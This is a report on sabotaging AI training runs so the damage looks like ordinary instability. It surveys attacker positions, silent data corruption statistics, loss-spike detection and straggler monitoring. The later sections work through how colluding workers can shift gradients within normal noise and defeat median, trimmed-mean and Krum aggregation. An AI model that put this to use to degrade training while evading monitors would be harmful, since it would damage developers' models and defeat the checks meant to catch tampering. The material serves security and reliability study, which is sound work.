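# Sabotage of AI training that looks like ordinary instability

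## What untargeted tampering is and where it can enter a training run

Untargeted tampering is deliberate interference with the training of an AI model, meant to make the model or the training run worse. The attacker doesn't plant a hidden trigger or aim for a particular output. The word "untargeted" comes from research on data poisoning, the planting of bad examples in training data, where *Securing AI Systems* (2025) uses it for attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Large training runs also go wrong by accident because chips fail, code has bugs, and the arithmetic sometimes becomes unstable, so an attacker who produced the same symptoms might never be suspected. Few cases are public, though ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with a model's training.

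### One step of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open release by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, has about 379 billion parameters and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, the long first stage. No single machine can do this, so developers spread the work over many. Most large runs rely on data parallelism, in which each worker (a machine or group of machines) holds a copy of the model and takes its own share of each batch of text. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes two phases, in which the workers first compute gradients on their own data, then combine those gradients and update the model.

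Each worker runs its share of the batch through its copy of the model and computes the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%, and a lower loss is better. The worker then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change as each parameter changed. The workers average their gradients using an all-reduce, a communication routine that combines numbers from all the machines and gives each machine the result. Every worker then applies the same update, so the copies of the model stay identical.

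Most developers clip the gradient before the update. If the gradient's norm, or overall size, exceeds a set limit, commonly 1.0, clipping scales the gradient down to that limit without changing its direction. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries.

An optimizer then turns the gradient into an update. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square. These make up the optimizer state. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, the rule for a parameter w is:

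m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m / (√v + ε) + λw)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, λ pulls parameters gently towards zero, and ε prevents division by zero. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) uses an ordinary configuration, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Each new gradient then makes up 10% of m, and about an eighth of that contribution remains 20 steps later. The average of squares decays more slowly, with 36% of a contribution left after 20 steps. A bad gradient therefore continues to affect updates after the step in which it arrives.

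A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters. If the run is to be resumable, the checkpoint must also include the optimizer state. The K2 Team published 68 checkpoints of its largest model, whose final weights alone take up 758 GB. When a run goes wrong, engineers can restart from an earlier checkpoint, called a rollback, but this works only if the checkpoint predates the damage.

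### What engineers watch

The main screen in a training run shows the loss at each step. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, names loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms as signals. A loss spike is a sharp jump in an otherwise stable curve, and *K2-V2* flags one when the loss is more than five standard deviations from normal. Many spikes recover, whereas divergence is a rise in loss from which training does not recover by itself.

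Engineers usually log the gradient norm before clipping, because the norm after clipping can never exceed the limit and would hide unusually large gradients. According to *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), isolated spikes can come from unusually difficult batches, while persistent growth, repeated extreme values, non-finite results, or a simultaneous rise in validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) point to real instability.

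The share of steps on which clipping takes effect is informative only when compared with the history of the same run or of closely related runs. In the 32 small runs of *Does the Mixer Matter* (2026), the gradient norm exceeded the limit of 1.0 on between 98.7% and 99.99% of steps after the warm-up, yet all 32 runs finished without any non-finite values. AdamW explains this, because if clipping shrinks every gradient by roughly the same factor, m and √v shrink together and the update barely changes.

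Then there is seed variation, the difference in results between honest runs that differ only in their random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. The measured differences are small but not zero:

- For a model of 50 million parameters, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found a standard deviation in validation loss of about 0.0027 over five seeds.
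- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found 0.0082 over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model with very little data.
- *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used another measure, the average gap between the loss curves of two runs, and got 0.011 when only the starting parameters changed and 0.016 when only the data order did.

Scores on individual tests vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even with the data order fixed.

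All of these are small models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) considers it too expensive to measure seed variation directly at large scale, and proposes using the scatter among a run's last few checkpoints instead. So the developer of a frontier model typically has one run and no identical, untampered run to compare it with. If the final loss is 0.005 higher than forecast, the developer can reasonably attribute the difference to bad luck.

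### Three aims, and some neighbours

An attacker can slow the model's learning, so that it learns less than it should from each batch of text and each hour of computing. An attacker can also cause loss spikes or make the run diverge, in which case the developer loses the work done since the last good checkpoint and has to spend staff time looking for the cause. The remaining aim is capability suppression, which leaves the finished model weak in one area while its overall performance looks normal.

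In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) distinguish attacks that prevent convergence from those that plant backdoors, and call the first kind "not very interesting". They argue that the attacker gains nothing afterwards, and that the operator knows about the attack and can block workers until it stops. The first reason fails when a rival gains from the delay itself. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) think states are unlikely to invest in such sabotage at current levels of AI capability, but find it plausible that they would once AI becomes central to weapons development.

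The other reason, that the victim notices, has more support. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that developers can usually detect general degradation by monitoring standard performance metrics, because the drop is large. Banerjee and Aarne also call sabotage relatively straightforward to detect. But Banerjee, writing alone on the same subject, says in a footnote that some attacks can hurt real-world performance without hurting benchmarks, and that the source of a visible drop may be hard to find. The footnote seems to describe the problem better than the main text, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has no reason to cause a large drop, and a developer who sees one still has to work out whether a person caused it.

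A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers in a model that otherwise behaves normally. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at test time. Untargeted tampering requires no action after training. An open outage, such as a flood of traffic that takes a data centre offline, visibly stops the run, and training can resume from the last checkpoint with an uncorrupted model. Theft of the weights breaches secrecy but does not change the model.

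An accidental fault is much harder to distinguish from tampering, because a failing chip and a saboteur can put the same wrong number in the same place. Researchers in distributed computing deliberately ignore the difference and call a worker Byzantine if it may send arbitrary updates, through fault or malice, possibly in collusion with others.

If someone alters a training run so that the finished model is poor at chemistry but normal at everything else, most published taxonomies would not call the tampering untargeted, because it has a target area. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies harm to a chosen group of inputs, and NIST classifies such attacks as targeted poisoning. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) describes attacks that corrupt one "victim class" while the other classes keep their accuracy, and it likewise treats them as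 an extension of targeted poisoning.

The chemistry case still counts as untargeted tampering, mainly because of how a defender would find it. It has no trigger, so a good set of ordinary chemistry questions can expose the weakness, while a search for secret phrases would find nothing. The attacker also hasn't chosen a particular output, since any wrong or weak answer serves their purpose. It would be a backdoor if the model failed at chemistry only when a prompt contained a certain code word, and targeted poisoning in the narrow sense if the model gave one specific false answer that the attacker had picked.

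### Integrity or availability?

Security specialists distinguish a system's integrity from its availability, and untargeted tampering is hard to classify as a loss of one or the other. NIST's general introduction to information security defines availability as timely and reliable access to information, and system integrity as the quality of a system that performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorized manipulation. By these definitions, a model that someone has secretly made worse has lost its integrity, even if it answers every query on time.

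Machine-learning researchers commonly classify attacks by their consequences, as *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) and NIST's machine-learning taxonomy do. They therefore classify general degradation as an attack on availability, because a sufficiently bad model is as useless as one that is offline. Banerjee and Aarne classify model sabotage as an attack on integrity instead, and reserve availability for the uptime of infrastructure, which they think market incentives already protect.

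Their choice is more useful for a developer because tampering breaks integrity first, and reduces availability only if the model arrives late or turns out unusable. A team that monitored only uptime could see no downtime for a month while someone degraded the gradients every day.

### Where an attacker could stand

The possible positions differ in what they expose and what they put within reach. In general terms:

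| Position | What the attacker can see | What the attacker can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training code and its libraries | Potentially everything the program handles: batches, gradients, parameters, settings | Potentially any part of the computation |
| Data pipeline | The training text and, for an insider, the filters, but not the gradients | The content, mix or order of the data |
| A compromised worker | Its own data, its copy of the model and the shared average | The gradient it contributes |
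| The link between sites | Gradients or parameters in transit, unless encryption hides them | The same numbers, unless the receiver verifies them |
| Firmware or chips | Raw numbers and operations, with few clues to their meaning | The results of arithmetic |

An attacker may be able to tamper with training code without access to the developer's own code. NIST counts third-party libraries, which are often open source, among the things an attacker might modify. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious add-on that sees the current batches and gradients but never the whole dataset. The paper classes the add-on's sabotage of convergence as an attack on availability.

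In the data pipeline, the weakest attacker in *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) can only reorder correctly labelled data, aiming to lower accuracy and lengthen training. Outsiders can also reach the pipeline by publishing text that a developer later collects from the web. Banerjee and Aarne describe this as "spray and pray" because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering.

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned data as the main route for both sabotage and backdoors. They exclude bugs planted in the training infrastructure from their scope, though they call them "quite plausible". Their ranking fits backdoors better than sabotage, because a backdoor has to get specific content into the model, while arithmetic errors can be enough to make a model worse.

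Compromising a worker machine is much like compromising its link to the server that combines the workers' results, and Baruch and colleagues allow for an attacker who does either. Their attacker does not need to see the honest workers' data and can estimate what honest results look like from the machines already under control. An attacker could also tamper with firmware or chips, which lie below all the software. This could resemble silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware gives a wrong result without signaling an error. NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying platforms to traditional cybersecurity, so someone who reads only the machine-learning literature will find little about tampering at this level.

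### Why one bad worker reaches every copy

With n workers, plain averaging computes (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n. If one worker's gradient is off by an error e, the average is off by e/n. Dividing by n protects a run against modest accidental errors. With 1,000 workers, an error as large as an honest gradient moves the average by a thousandth of that gradient's size. But e can be arbitrarily large. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that a single malicious worker can shift the mean in any direction and break the convergence of the whole run. Robust aggregation addresses this by replacing the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of any minority of workers.

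Clipping the averaged gradient offers limited protection because it caps the gradient's size but doesn't change its direction. If an error is large enough to outweigh the honest workers' contributions to the average, the direction still comes mostly from the attacker. An error that large would show up in the gradient norm logged before clipping, but a smaller one, or one spread over several workers, might not.

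Workers can also corrupt the gradient while averaging it. In the version of all-reduce that Gorbunov and colleagues build on, each worker averages one slice of the gradient for all the others, and a malicious worker could return a false result for its slice.

Whatever the source of the error, the all-reduce normally sends the same wrong average to every worker. Each worker applies it, it enters both running averages in the optimizer state, and the next checkpoint saves the result. Engineers who compare the workers' copies of the model will find that they match.

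## The faults and instabilities that large runs already suffer

Large training runs break down every few hours, almost always for ordinary reasons. The best-known public example is Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every 3.1 hours. Engineers at ByteDance quote 2.78 hours for the same run, which implies 466 stops and so probably includes planned ones. Meta attributed six of the unexpected stops (1.4%) to silent data corruption (SDC), or one every nine days.

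### Interruptions and bugs

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger and more recent count, covering incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. There were 39,687 explicit failures, which left an error message or exit code pointing to the cause, and 6,096 implicit failures, which didn't. Of the implicit failures, 5,506 were jobs that hung, 442 were jobs that slowed down, and 148 were jobs that produced NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0. The paper's table of incidents has no row for loss spikes.

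On average, there was about one failure for every 17 jobs. That average is misleading for a large run, because most jobs on such a platform are presumably small. Wan and colleagues also plot a job on 1,000 GPUs whose ten days of training consisted of 28 separate runs. Infrastructure faults ended some of those runs, and engineers stopped others to change the training method.

The same symptom can have quite different causes. In jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents from a single month:

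| Symptom | Infrastructure (hardware, storage and so on) | Engineers' code | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job hangs | 21 | 5 | 26 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| NaN values | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Infrastructure accounts for 45 of these and code for 47, so an engineer who knew only that one of the three things had happened could do little better than guess between the two causes.

The code also keeps changing while the model trains. In the three months, ByteDance's engineers deliberately restarted jobs 9,582 times to adjust code or data. When a job fails just after such a change, they can't easily tell whether the new code or a newly assigned machine is to blame. Their recovery system allows for human error by going back to the previous version of the code. This would also undo a malicious change if it was recent and in code that the system restores.

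Many failures are resolved without anyone finding the cause. Across the 19 largest jobs, which ran on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine that the monitoring had flagged resolved 32.52% of failures, and returning to older code resolved another 9.20%. Trying again resolved 22.70%. The system treats these last failures as passing faults, such as a network link that briefly dropped, and continues training. They went away without a confirmed cause, and engineers had little reason to keep looking once the job was running again. Only 1.23% of failures needed the full procedure for unexplained faults, in which engineers replay the job on different groups of machines to find the bad one. These percentages fit a total of 163 failures, in which case 1.23% is two failures.

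Healthy machines running correct code can also give slightly different results. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. In *SDCs in the Wild*, another ByteDance study, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one training configuration over several network layouts and got different losses, because the layout affects the order in which the all-reduce adds gradients. A network card that fails mid-run can change the layout. Unless the developer has fixed the order of these operations, a small unexplained difference in loss is weak evidence of a fault or sabotage.

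### Loss spikes in older and newer runs

Hardware is probably not the main source of instability. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) attributes many instabilities to model design, the training procedure, data quality, or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

While training PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model described in 2022, Google's engineers saw roughly 20 loss spikes despite clipping gradients. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the spikes did not return, so the data alone could not have caused them.

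Some newer runs have been much more stable. DeepSeek reported at the end of 2024 that training DeepSeek-V3 had involved no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes. Moonshot AI reported in July 2025 that it had trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any loss spikes.

These claims deserve some caution because developers choose which runs to write about, and DeepSeek's wording does not rule out spikes that did recover. Developers also disagree on what counts as a spike. ByteDance monitors for a fivefold increase in the loss or gradient norm, while the K2 Team's limit is five standard deviations, and many disturbances that exceed the K2 Team's limit would not reach ByteDance's.

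Still, a saboteur's loss spike would have been easier to hide in PaLM's training than in Kimi K2's. PaLM's training had about twenty spikes, and the engineers already had a routine for dealing with them. Kimi K2's had none, so somebody would surely have asked what caused the first one. A spike-free baseline is much less useful for detecting tampering that never causes a spike.

### Chips that give wrong answers

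Hardware can still cause spikes in current runs. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs in which one faulty GPU made the loss and gradient norm jump. The curves returned to normal after engineers removed the GPU and resumed training.

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs from ByteDance's clusters that they had confirmed as sources of SDC. Ten had failed offline checks with real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted live training. Only 25% of the faults appeared in tests before deployment, while another 25% appeared within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggests that repeated heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU starts giving wrong results, it usually gives them increasingly often.

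These faults are hard to reproduce. When the team replayed the calculations that had raised the alarm, some GPUs went wrong every time and others only about once in a hundred million attempts. Many GPUs failed only on particular operations, number formats or ranges of input. Their temperatures, clock frequencies and memory-error counts looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

Synthetic tests, which run generic calculations such as repeated matrix multiplications, missed over 60% of the defective devices for these reasons. Lei and colleagues similarly found that the vendor's diagnostic tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, but those eight had already passed ByteDance's initial screening, which had removed the machines with easily detected faults. The true miss rate could be higher in both studies, because the researchers could count only the missed devices that they eventually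 caught by another method.

In one incident, ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The first two runs spiked in a similar way, and the next two proceeded normally. Four of the remaining six spiked, but at completely different steps. A bug in the code would usually cause trouble at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware and confirmed that a GPU was defective. If they had stopped after the fourth run, they could reasonably have concluded that the problem had gone away.

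Wrong results can also lead engineers to the wrong part of the program. In another case, a faulty GPU corrupted a count of tokens, and the job crashed several lines later, in correct code, because two arrays no longer had matching sizes. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers usually look for software bugs first, often for days or weeks, and consider hardware only after ruling out every software explanation.

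All of these GPUs came to the engineers' attention somehow, so they may be unusually bad. Lei and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking for faults in jobs that seemed healthy. Their detection system, AEGIS, checked selected calculations during 35 million GPU-hours of production training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Fifteen of the incidents had set off none of the usual alarms, and the other three had shown up as training failures, such as a NaN loss.

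The faults were intermittent, but every incident that AEGIS detected was reproducible on the GPU where it had occurred, after intervals ranging from seconds to days. On one faulty GPU, the team trained a small model 50 times with identical settings, and only one run had a different loss. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was about −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead. Another GPU passed every offline test after a reboot and failed again a month later.

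Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as a source of silent data corruption because ByteDance's GPUs have error-correcting memory. But Lei and colleagues, at the same company, found a GPU in which a single bit had changed between being written to memory and being read back, and the error correction had not reacted. This one case is a reason not to exclude memory, though it doesn't show that memory is a common source. Neither team reports corruption in communication between machines. Lei and colleagues think several layers of error checking probably prevent it.

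AEGIS also raised one alarm for what looked like a hardware fault but was a software bug, so either can be mistaken for the other. The training code had read invalid input data and then written outside its allotted memory, which changed the result of a calculation.

The form that corrupted values take helps explain why so many faults are silent. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. They forced individual points in the circuit to stay at 0 or 1 and recorded about 600 million corrupted values. Just over half were zero, and 48.31% were other valid but wrong numbers. Only 1.01% were NaN or infinity, the values that training software most commonly checks for.

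The 1.01% figure is a share of corrupted values, not of faults. A single fault can corrupt millions of values, and one NaN among them may spoil the loss and raise an alarm, so checks for NaN should catch more than 1% of faulty chips. Three of the 18 incidents at ByteDance (17%) were visible failures, although with so few incidents the real share could easily be half or double that.

### How often this happens

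The study by Lei and colleagues recorded 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs, which uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, would have an incident about every eight days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google estimated one SDC event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The two rates are similar, but this may be partly luck, because Google used its own chips and probably a different number of them.

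The same arithmetic works for Meta's six stops and for parts of ByteDance's data. The rows for the two halves assume that ByteDance used equal numbers of GPU-hours in each:

| What the engineers counted | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance, everything AEGIS confirmed | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| ByteDance, first half of the deployment | 13 | 1.3 million | 6 days |
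| ByteDance, second half | 5 | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| ByteDance, visible training failures only | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 days |
| Meta, Llama 3 stops attributed to SDC | 6 | 3.5 million | 15 days |

The rate fell in the second half because the engineers kept removing faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that many faults appear after about a year, which suggests that the rate wouldn't fall to zero.

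Meta's rate of visible failures is more than three times ByteDance's, but the counts of three and six are too small to establish a real difference. AEGIS may also have led engineers to remove some GPUs before they failed visibly. Even with the total of 18 incidents, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 5 to 14 days between incidents on 10,000 GPUs, and repeated incidents on the same GPU widen that range.

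The AEGIS count is probably somewhat low. The system checked only a sample of some calculations and did not check others at all, and the engineers found one more faulty GPU by other means. Another GPU set off six warnings in a month, but nobody could reproduce its fault offline.

If the rate per GPU stays the same, larger runs will have incidents more often. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a size that Wan and colleagues say xAI has reached, would have one about every 19 hours. A developer at that scale should expect some silent corruption in any run that lasts for months, so a corrupted calculation is not, by itself, evidence of sabotage.

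### What wrong results do to the model

Most silent faults seem to do little damage, but some can do severe damage. The most direct evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for giving wrong results in its tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both at the same time. Their compiler fixed the order of operations, and they confirmed that all the healthy machines gave identical results, so any difference within a pair had to come from the fault.

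They first looked at individual calculations inside the model. After each one, they replaced the faulty machine's result with the healthy machine's, which stopped errors from accumulating. Three of the 15 machines made no errors at all in this experiment. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation. The errors tended to come in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

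They then compared whole gradients, copying the healthy machine's parameters to the faulty one after every step. Their measure was the worst error relative to the size of the true gradient:

worst-case ratio = max over steps of ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖

Here g is the healthy machine's gradient, g′ is the faulty machine's, and ‖·‖ is the norm. The largest ratio on any machine was 5.1%, and on eight of the 15 machines it was below 1%. Wildly wrong individual values had little effect on the gradient as a whole.

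These models trained entirely on one faulty machine. In a large run with 1,000 workers, averaging would shrink the 5.1% error to about 0.005%.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate over a few thousand steps of pre-training. The loss on every faulty machine stayed nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one, but the parameters drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors until step 450, when its parameters also began to drift. The parameters drifted at a similar speed on most of the machines, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how quickly the paths separate.

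Drift of this kind may be harmless. Two honest runs with different random seeds also end up with different parameters, and both models can be equally good. Ma and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a narrower task. They used Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, changing the seed on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the model's answers. On the faulty machines, with one exception, at most 6.2% of the answers changed, and accuracy stayed close to the healthy machine's 90.8%.

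The exception was a machine on which the loss spiked near the end of training. The resulting model got every CosmosQA question wrong, whereas the model had scored 56% before fine-tuning. The same machine produced ordinary results on the other two tests scored in Ma and colleagues' main results. Loss also spiked on other machines, but in the middle of training, and those models recovered. The harm therefore depended on the task and the timing as well as on the chip.

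The study has limits. The pre-training runs were short and had no spikes, while real runs last hundreds of thousands of steps. The provider's tests had already caught all 15 machines, so the sample may leave out subtler faults. Measuring a fault can also change how often it causes errors. One machine made errors only rarely when the researchers compared every calculation, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. The researchers think the extra checking slowed the chips and put them under less strain. Zheng and colleagues also saw the error rates of two defective GPUs fall when they added heavy monitoring.

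Simulated faults allow many more experiments but are less realistic. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted values during 1% of the training steps of two small models and compared the immediate change in loss with the change at the end. Some errors caused a large jump in loss that later steps mostly corrected. Errors in queries and keys, which determine the earlier tokens a language model attends to, changed the loss only modestly at first but left the largest difference at the end. An engineer who ranked incidents by the height of the loss spike could therefore overlook the ones that did the most lasting harm. Both models had fewer than 140 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

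Xia and colleagues simulated passing errors, whereas the faults at ByteDance kept coming back on the same GPUs. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, studied that case with 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models, which had 124 million and 355 million parameters. They first simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, and then reproduced the resulting error patterns on one of the 16 GPUs that trained each model. They describe four kinds of bad outcome:

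- The loss spikes now and then and returns to normal each time.
- The spikes come so often that training stalls and the loss keeps rising.
- The loss settles at a worse level, without any NaN values or other obvious sign of trouble.
- The loss looks normal while the parameters slowly move away from those of the fault-free run.

Between 57% and 76% of runs, depending on the model and number format, finished with a perplexity within 1% of the fault-free result. Tyagi and colleagues chose this threshold because their own fault-free runs varied by up to 1%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 1% difference corresponds to about 0.01 in loss, which is in the range of variation between seeds that other researchers have measured in small models.

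The number format had a strong effect on how the remaining runs failed. FP16 and BF16 store each number in 16 bits, and FP8 uses only eight. For the smaller model, the results were:

| Format | Within 1% of the fault-free result | Finished, but more than 1% off | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP16 | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient of the three because its surviving models varied the least. A developer who mainly wanted to avoid interruptions would disagree, since FP8 runs crashed two and a half times as often as FP16 runs. But a slightly worse finished model may be harder to notice than a crash.

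When the fault was active on 1% of steps or fewer, the final perplexity was indistinguishable from normal. Damage appeared only from 5% upwards, and faults that began earlier in training did more harm. These thresholds come from small models on 16 GPUs, so they shouldn't be treated as safe limits for a large run, where a single faulty GPU contributes a smaller share of the average but training lasts much longer.

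Errors in the gradients of the model's weights had little effect. Tyagi and colleagues credit the optimizer's running averages, which smooth out a bad gradient, and the averaging across GPUs, which dilutes it. Errors in the earlier stages of the calculation did more damage, which they attribute to those errors occurring before the averaging. That explanation seems incomplete, because a gradient distorted by an early error still goes into the same average. The difference may be that one early error can spread to a large part of the gradient, while an error in the gradient itself does not spread.

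Tyagi and colleagues also gave some of the larger models two language tests, the Children's Book Test and the Winograd Schema Challenge. Models whose loss had spiked and recovered, or whose parameters had drifted while the loss looked normal, had close to normal perplexity but scored measurably lower on both tests than the fault-free model. Scores also vary between fault-free runs, so small drops in a few models are weaker evidence than the thousands of perplexity results. If further tests confirm these drops, a faulty chip can make a model worse at a task without leaving any sign in the loss curve.

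## Slowing a model's learning with updates that look normal

A training run can fall behind schedule because the machines complete fewer steps per hour or because each step improves the model less than it should. A drop in steps per hour shows up in timing measurements and doesn't harm the model itself. Steps that improve the model too little still take the usual time, and much of the research on Byzantine workers is about attackers who cause this second kind of slowdown.

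### Fewer steps per hour

The all-reduce can't finish until every worker has contributed, so one slow machine, called a straggler, delays all the others. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 pre-training jobs that ran on at least 128 GPUs at ByteDance between January and May 2024. They recorded how long each operation took, then simulated each job with the slow operations taking only as long as their peers. By this measure, stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower, and the worst-affected jobs wasted 45% of their computing resources.

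Faulty servers caused few of these delays. More often, the delays occurred because engineers had divided the model unevenly between machines, some batches contained longer texts than others, or programs paused to clear unused memory. Other studies attribute a larger share of delays to hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study in which slow components affected 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by about 35% on average.

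*Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes machines at Amazon that passed the standard health checks but lagged in real training. A GPU at 77 °C ran at 1.38 GHz, while one at 50 °C ran at 1.93 GHz. When a network adapter failed, the software quietly sent its traffic through another GPU's adapter, which added about 0.3 seconds to a step that should have taken 8.4 seconds.

Amazon now compares each machine with its peers in the same job and tests suspicious ones offline. Liu and colleagues report that the average step time fell from 17 seconds to 10, and variation between runs from 20% to 1%. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, and other improvements may have contributed.

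The system wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy machines and missed 7.8% of slow ones. If those rates held in a cluster where 1% of machines were slow, about 13 of every 14 flagged machines would be healthy. Engineers who get that many false alarms will mostly reset or replace a flagged machine without asking why it was slow.

Not every developer has such a system. Lablup helped run a cluster of 63 machines, with 504 GPUs in total, that was training a 102-billion-parameter model. The operators had no tool to measure the speed of each step, so they recognised slow machines only when whole training sessions ran at different speeds. Over 73 days, three machines accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a machine out of training.

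So if an attacker slowed down a few machines, the slowdown could easily pass for an ordinary fault, but the gain would be modest. Amazon replaces a machine immediately if it slows the job by 20% or more, and at the next checkpoint if the slowdown is around 10%. Smaller slowdowns could last longer, but they would delay training by only a few percent. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) proposes giving equivalent workers identical work and flagging any that stays slower than the majority. This would locate the slow machine whether the cause was sabotage or a blocked fan. It would miss a change in shared code that slowed every machine equally, but engineers could still see that training steps took longer than in earlier runs.

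### Less progress per step

Honest workers' gradients differ a lot, because each comes from a small share of the data. *A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch and colleagues, shows that several colluding workers can exploit this variation by all shifting their updates in the same direction, each by an amount that is normal for a single worker. These shifts remain in the average after the honest workers' errors have largely cancelled. Earlier defences looked for outliers, because earlier work assumed that an attacker had to send wildly wrong updates to do any harm.

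Take a single parameter. Suppose that the honest workers' gradients for it have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and that 20% of all workers collude. Each colluder reports a value one standard deviation below the honest mean, which is −0.08. The average is then:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × (−0.08) = 0

The parameter stops learning. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest workers report a value below −0.08 at each step, so the colluders' value doesn't look odd.

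More generally, if a fraction α of the workers report values z standard deviations below the honest mean μ, the average is μ − αzσ, where σ is the standard deviation. The attack works well when the noise is large compared with the mean. If each worker processed 100 times as many examples per step, σ would fall to 0.01, and the same collusion would lower the average only from 0.02 to 0.018.

A large total batch doesn't guarantee this protection, because the developer divides it among many workers. Averaging the updates from n workers shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. If the average over 100 workers has noise as large as its mean, each worker's own noise is ten times the mean. A single worker that shifts its update one standard deviation against the mean then removes 10% of the progress on that parameter.

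### Why the filters did worse than plain averaging

Researchers had proposed several robust aggregation rules by 2019. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum keeps one worker's whole update and discards the rest. If up to m of the n workers may be malicious, it keeps the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours.

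Suppose that two of ten workers collude. The eight honest workers report −0.13, −0.06, −0.03, 0.00, 0.04, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.17, which have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. The two colluders each report −0.08.

| Rule | Eight honest workers alone | With the two colluders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.02 | 0 |
| Median | 0.02 | −0.015 |
| Trimmed mean (drops two at each end) | 0.018 | −0.012 |
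| Krum (m = 2) | 0.00 | −0.03 |

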